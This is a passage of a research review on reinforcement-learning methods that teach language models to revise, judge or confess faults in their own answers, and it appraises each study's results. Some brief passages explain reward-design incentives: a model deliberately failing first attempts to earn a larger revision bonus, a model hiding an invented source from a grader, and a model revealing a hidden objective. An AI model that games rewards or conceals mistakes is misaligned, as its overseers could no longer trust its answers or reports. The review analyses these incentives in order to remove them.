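1. In the first stage, the researchers reward right second attempts and add a strong penalty if the first attempts drift away from those of the original model. The model therefore cannot earn more by answering better at first, and has to make its second attempts better than its first ones.
2. In the second stage, the researchers reward both attempts and add a bonus to the second one.

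Let r₁ and r₂ be 1 if the first and second attempts are right and 0 if they are wrong. The second attempt then earns

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

where α sets the size of the bonus. Kumar and colleagues used α = 10, which gives four possible cases.

| First attempt | Second attempt | r₂ | Bonus | Reward for second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| right | right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
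| wrong | wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The first attempt receives only r₁. If it also received credit for the later reward, the model could increase its total reward by failing on purpose, because a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11 in total, compared with 2 for two right answers.

On average, the bonus gives the model as much incentive to keep a right answer as to repair a wrong one. After a wrong first attempt, a right second attempt earns 11 and a wrong one earns 0. After a right first attempt, a right second attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns −10, so the difference is again 11. The bonus therefore mainly makes the second attempt count for much more than the first. A single update can still favour repairs, because the algorithm compares several exchanges about the same problem, and some of these begin with a wrong answer and others with a right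 one.

Removing parts of the method reduced the gain from the first attempt to the second. The gain was 4.4 points with the full method, 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage. The test had 500 problems, so the bonus accounts for a net difference of only nine answers. The gain fell furthest, to 0.2 points, when the first attempts no longer came from the model as it learned. This supports the explanation that the earlier training went wrong because the errors it used didn't match the model's own.

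### Where SCoRe's gains came from

Before SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH fell by 11.2 points when it revised its answers. After training, revision raised its accuracy by 4.4 points. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which the model did on 15.8% of all problems before training and 1.4% after. Only 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers, which rose from 4.6% of all problems to 5.8%.

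Much of the 15.6-point improvement reflects how badly the untrained model reacted to the instruction between attempts. The instruction included the sentence "There might be an error in the solution above", which encourages the model to change right answers. When Kumar and colleagues used the Self-Refine procedure on the same untrained model, revision lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point. Compared with that result, SCoRe's advantage is 5.4 points, of which 2.6 come from correcting more wrong answers and 2.8 from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

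First attempts also improved, by 7.4 points, about a third of the 23-point rise in second-attempt accuracy. Ordinary training on single attempts improved first attempts slightly more, but the resulting model's best accuracy was 61.8%, on its first attempt, while the SCoRe model reached 64.4% on its second. Better first attempts therefore don't explain all of SCoRe's gain, although the SCoRe model had to write two solutions to reach 64.4%.

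In one published example of self-correction, the SCoRe model was asked for the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It first multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it made the calculation easier by replacing 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying. This gave 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3. The model did not point out its earlier mistake.

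In programming, by contrast, most of the gain came from repairing more wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues trained another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, on basic Python tasks from a collection called MBPP and tested it on a separate set, HumanEval. The gain from revision rose from 3.0 points to 12.2. The repair rate rose from 17% to 32% and the break rate fell from 9% to 6%. First-attempt accuracy slipped from 53.7% to 52.4%, so better first attempts do not explain the gain. The result fits the hypothesis that training can make a model less attached to its earlier answers, but HumanEval is small, and the extra repairs amount to about a dozen programs.

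The same experiment shows that repairing another model's errors and correcting one's own are different skills. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs by PaLM 2, almost as many as after SCoRe (60.6%), but its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own programs.

Revision under SCoRe also raised accuracy more than sampling extra answers did. Taking the most common answer from 32 solutions per MATH problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using the same budget for 16 solutions and one revision of each raised it by 10.5 points. Over ten attempts, however, accuracy rose only slightly after the second.

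SCoRe's results were weaker on a smaller model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Its first-attempt accuracy on MATH rose from 16.8% to 23.0%, but a second attempt added only 1.0 point. The improvement carried over to two other sets of mathematics problems, where a second attempt added 2.3 and 1.3 points. Kumar and colleagues also saw the Gemini model occasionally correct itself within a single attempt, although training did not specifically reward this. They report this from examples and did not measure the effect.

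### Telling the model that its answer was wrong

SCoRe needs two stages because a model that isn't told whether its first answer was right often does well to repeat it. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) removed the incentive to repeat by telling the model when it was wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,000 mathematics questions and gave it a random number of attempts at each, from one to five. After a wrong answer, they prompted it to try alternatives and told it how many attempts remained. A right answer on any attempt earned the full reward, so the model lost nothing by using early attempts to explore.

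On five mathematics benchmarks, allowing a second attempt raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 52.5%. A comparison model trained on single attempts improved only from 42.3% to 43.2%. These averages imply that the first model corrected about 13% of its wrong answers on the second attempt and the comparison model less than 2%. The comparison model's low rate matches the repetition that Liu and colleagues found after single-turn training.

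The exchange ended once the model answered correctly, so the break rate was zero by design. The result concerns the model's use of feedback, not its detection of errors. In one published example, the model was asked for which c the inequality x(3x + 1) < c holds exactly when x lies between −7/3 and 2. In its first reasoning trace, it considered both 140/3 and 14 and chose 140/3. After it was told this was wrong, it gave the correct answer, 14. It could have reached that answer by elimination, without finding its mistake.

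Chung and colleagues also report that the model trained with several attempts did slightly better on first attempts, averaging 45.4% against 43.5% for the comparison model. The advantage comes from the AIME and AMC competitions, which contain only a few dozen problems each. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, the two largest sets, the model trained with several attempts scored 2.0 and 3.6 points lower. The evidence of improvement is therefore much stronger for second attempts than for first ones.

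### Alternating between solving and revising

*ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to revise without feedback, using a simpler reward than SCoRe's. In one training step, the model solves a group of problems. In the next, it receives one of its own solutions to each problem with a general request to review and improve it, without being told whether the solution was right. Both steps reward only a right final answer.

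The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and OLMo3-7B-Instruct on MATH problems and tested them on five benchmarks. They report pass@4, the chance that at least one of four sampled answers is right. The last column in the table, calculated from their averages, gives the share of first-round failures that revision removed. GRPO and DAPO are methods that train only on solving.

| Model and training | Before revision | After revision | Share of failures removed |
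|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 56.0% | 64.1% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 62.2% | 67.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B, DAPO | 64.5% | 69.0% | 13% |
| Qwen3-4B, ThinkTwice | 65.6% | 71.9% | 18% |
| OLMo3-7B, no further training | 58.7% | 63.4% | 11% |
| OLMo3-7B, GRPO | 62.5% | 66.1% | 10% |
| OLMo3-7B, DAPO | 62.1% | 66.7% | 12% |
| OLMo3-7B, ThinkTwice | 64.2% | 69.4% | 14% |

ThinkTwice was 4.5 points ahead of GRPO on the Qwen model after revision, but it was already 3.4 points ahead before revision, so most of its advantage came from better first attempts. On the OLMo model, first attempts accounted for about half of the advantage. The exception was AIME, the hardest benchmark, where ThinkTwice's lead on the Qwen model grew from 5.1 points before revision to 11.5 after it.

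The Qwen results also suggest that training only on solving can weaken revision. Before training, revision removed 18% of failures. After GRPO it removed 14%, while after ThinkTwice it still removed 18%. The failures that remain after training are probably harder, so staying at 18% may itself be an improvement. By this measure, however, ThinkTwice preserved an existing ability to revise more than it created a new one.

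Pass@4 is a poor measure of breakage because a problem still counts as solved if revision spoils one answer but another of the four is right. Jiao and colleagues therefore tracked repair and break rates, though only on the training problems. ThinkTwice's repair rate stayed above GRPO's throughout and peaked about halfway through training. Its break rate fell almost to zero in the second half, while GRPO's was more than five times the rate at ThinkTwice's best checkpoint.

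ThinkTwice calls this pattern "rectify-then-fortify" because the model first learns mainly to correct errors and later mainly to preserve right answers. Much of the shift occurs because more of the model's first answers are right as training continues. Kumar and colleagues had found that a plain reward soon made Gemini repeat its answers. That collapse looks much the same as preserving right answers if one counts only changes, but the higher repair rate distinguishes the two. It is uncertain why the plain reward worked better in ThinkTwice, since the two experiments used different models and algorithms, and ThinkTwice also used separate training steps for solving problems.

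Some of the repairs may come from giving the model more room to write, more than from its judging the first answer. Jiao and colleagues describe cases in which the model left a promising first solution incomplete and finished it in the revision.

Each model also revised every other model's solutions, to separate revision from first attempts. ThinkTwice produced the best results regardless of which model had written the first solution. Its revision skill therefore extends to other models' answers, although a model that is better at solving problems can also improve a bad solution by starting again.

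### Training on failed attempts

Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, used revision mainly as a source of extra training examples. Their method, CIPO, starts from ordinary training on single answers. It then shows the model its own recent attempts, samples eight revisions of each and rewards the correct ones. CIPO adjusts the mix of failed and successful attempts during training. If the model starts revising correct answers into wrong ones, CIPO shows it more successful attempts.

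CIPO raised Qwen3-4B's average first-attempt score on six mathematics benchmarks from 46.8% to 64.4%. GRPO raised it to 59.8%, or to 61.1% with twice as many answers per question. The 61.1% figure is a reasonably fair comparison because CIPO samples eight ordinary answers and eight revisions.

Ren and colleagues tested correction separately on CriticBench, where a model has to correct solutions it is given. They had trained the model only on mathematics, so the other three columns measure transfer. All figures are percentages.

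| Training | Mathematics | Commonsense | Symbolic | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.6 | 49.1 | 86.7 | 71.6 |
| GRPO | 70.7 | 48.9 | 89.8 | 72.3 |
| CIPO | 75.4 | 48.7 | 92.7 | 74.5 |

Correction improved on symbolic and algorithmic tasks but not on commonsense questions, where a model needs to know a fact and can't find the error by calculating. A coding model trained the same way corrected an average of 65.0% of faulty programs on DebugBench, compared with 62.5% after GRPO and 60.8% before training.

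CriticBench also measures critique, the ability to judge whether a solution is right. CIPO barely improved on GRPO in critique, averaging 75.5% against 75.2%. On mathematics, the scores were 94.0% and 93.9%. The models were already good at judging these solutions, and CIPO's advantage in correction seems to come from better repairs once an error is found, or from better solving. A single correction score also can't separate gains from fixing more wrong answers from gains from breaking fewer correct ones.

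CIPO subtracts a penalty, λ, whenever the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. When Ren and colleagues removed the penalty, average first-attempt accuracy fell from 64.4% to 57.4%, below GRPO's. They conclude that the penalty prevents overcorrection.

This explanation does not fit the printed formulas, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose the model revises a right answer eight times and gets it wrong in two of them. Without a penalty, the rewards are 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the right revisions have an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. With λ = 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, and the advantages are the same. If the software compares revisions of the same answer with each other, as the formulas imply, the penalty cancels out. Either the software groups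 the revisions differently or something else caused the drop, such as chance differences between training runs.

### Training a model to judge its answers

Rewarding revision trains a model both to find errors and to produce something better. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained error-finding on its own. For each of three Qwen2.5 models, they trained one copy to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were right, with no reward for solving anything. Half of those solutions were right and half were wrong, so always giving the same verdict would earn little reward.

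The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and accuracy at judging solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. All figures are percentages.

| Model size | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
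| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to check answers makes a model better at solving problems, but that learning to solve problems does not make it better at checking. The results for the two smaller models fit this claim. In the 7-billion-parameter model, however, training to solve improved checking by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points gained from training to check. The asymmetry may therefore weaken as models grow, but the study included no larger ones.

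Training to judge and training to solve produced similar solving scores, but for the smallest model this is partly because neither helped much. When its most common answer over many samples was graded, it scored 52.2% on MATH-500 before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. On some hard competitions, the 7-billion-parameter model did worse after training to judge than after training to solve, scoring 11.7% rather than 18.1% on AIME 2025.

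Another experiment tested whether training a model to judge finished answers would help it recover from mistakes partway through a solution. Chen and colleagues took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 rewrite their beginnings to include mistakes, and asked the models to continue. The model trained to judge answers recovered significantly more often than the others. The model trained to solve problems did only marginally better than the original model.

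This experiment is some of the best evidence that revision can carry over from one kind of earlier output to another. The researchers rewarded the model's verdicts on complete answers, and it got better at correcting steps in unfinished ones. The two 7-billion-parameter models were about equally good at solving problems on average, so better solving is unlikely to explain the result at that size. But every partial answer in the test contained a mistake, so the experiment measures how often a model fixes mistakes, not how often it introduces them into correct work.

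After training to judge, models also wrote much shorter solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,152 tokens, about a quarter of the 4,458 it averaged after training to solve. Chen and colleagues suggest that it stopped making checks that changed nothing and checked only when an error was likely. They didn't count the checks, and training on verdicts may have made the model write less for other reasons. Still, the model recovered better while writing less, which is further evidence that the amount of checking in a trace is a weak indicator of how well a model corrects itself.

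Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average solving scores for the smallest and largest models, 22.7% and 40.3%. ThinkTwice also alternates between solving problems and working on an earlier solution.

### Training a model to leave a failing line of reasoning

The methods above mostly train a model to revise or judge complete solutions. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, trained a reasoning model to recover from the beginnings of its own failed traces. They wanted to address a practical problem with training questions that a model already answers correctly almost every time. Such questions hardly affect the model's weights, because traces with the same reward all have an advantage of zero. If a model is right 95% of the time, all 16 traces in a group will be right 44% of the time.

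Their method makes the rare failures more common.

1. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, writes 128 traces for each of 7,500 MATH training questions. The researchers keep the 2,147 questions that it answered correctly 121 to 127 times.
2. They take one failed trace for each question and cut it at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length.
3. The model continues several times from each cut, and the researchers keep the opening from which it succeeds closest to half the time.
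4. They train the model by reinforcement learning to continue from these openings, with a reward for a right final answer.

The model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, where it started each problem from scratch, rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training reached 40.7% on the same questions and 40.9% on the full MATH set, but it reached 44.0% on an equal number of new questions of medium difficulty. The higher scores may therefore come mostly from training on usefully difficult questions, and they alone don't show that the model had become better at leaving a bad line of reasoning.

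Kim and colleagues tested recovery directly by giving models partial traces to continue. When the earlier steps were wrong, accuracy fell more slowly after their training than after ordinary training. However, their model benefited less than the comparison models from correct earlier steps, because it was more likely to depart from them. Kim and colleagues describe this drawback as mild and outweighed by the gain.

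This is the same trade-off as between repairs and breaks. Every opening in the training data came from a failed trace, so distrusting the earlier reasoning was often right. The model seems to have learned both to recognise bad reasoning and, to some extent, to trust its earlier reasoning less in general. Mixing in openings from successful traces might lessen this drawback, since right-to-right examples reduced breaks for Gemini. However, those examples also reduced repairs.

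A model's failures also change as it learns. Performance eventually levelled off with a fixed set of openings and rose again when the researchers collected new failures from the improved model. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that a model needs to practise on the mistakes it currently makes.

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, instead had another language model write the first step of a solution with one deliberate error, then trained Qwen3-4B to continue from it. Some errors were calculation slips and others were faulty reasoning, such as a misapplied rule. In one test example, the planted step gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n.

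After training on a mixture of flawed and clean openings, the model solved 24 of 100 problems that began with a flawed step, compared with 19 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 20 with no further training. Both trained versions scored 41% on clean problems, so better problem-solving in general probably doesn't explain the difference. The result is in the same direction as Kim and colleagues'.

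But the experiment is too small to establish the effect. With 100 problems, each score has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a five-point difference could easily arise by chance. Amjith and colleagues also conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning makes a model easier to mislead, but they base this on a difference of one problem (19 solved instead of 20). Training was also brief, with 150 steps and two answers per question. Even the best version solved far fewer problems after a flawed step than without one.

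A model can also leave a failing line of reasoning by starting again. The Re² method (2026) uses reinforcement learning to encourage this, and it raised the rate of restarts from 0.5% to over 30%, which is good evidence that rewards can make a rare kind of revision common. The rate doesn't show how often the model abandoned a sound attempt rather than a failing one. In the experiments that deleted a "thinking trap" from a failed trace, more than 80% of the new continuations still failed, so starting again is often not enough on hard problems.

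### Training a model to admit a fault

A model can also acknowledge a fault in an answer without changing it. In *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, OpenAI trains a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a separate confession about whether the answer has faults. The developers reward the confession for honesty and the answer for quality, and the confession does not affect the answer's reward.

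Rewarding the answer and the confession separately removes a reason to hide mistakes. Suppose a model invents a source and the grader doesn't notice. If one reward covered both, the model could lose the reward for its answer by admitting the invention. With separate rewards, it keeps that reward and receives another for the honest admission. The training therefore affects whether the model defends its answer with unsupported reasons, but doesn't directly push it to correct the answer.

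Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) used imitation instead. Their self-report fine-tuning trains a model on examples of admitting a factual mistake when a user asks about it. They report that the habit carried over to a very different kind of admission, in which the model revealed a hidden objective from its instructions.

When a model confesses that an answer is unreliable, the user learns not to rely on it but doesn't get a better one. Confessions could still make revision safer by identifying which answers to revise. Out of 100 answers, at the rates in OpenAI's hallucination tests, revising every answer would put all 58 sound ones at risk. Revising only those with a confession would put about 11 sound ones at risk and miss only about 3 invented ones. Whether the revised answers were better would depend on the model's repair rate, which the confession reward does not raise.
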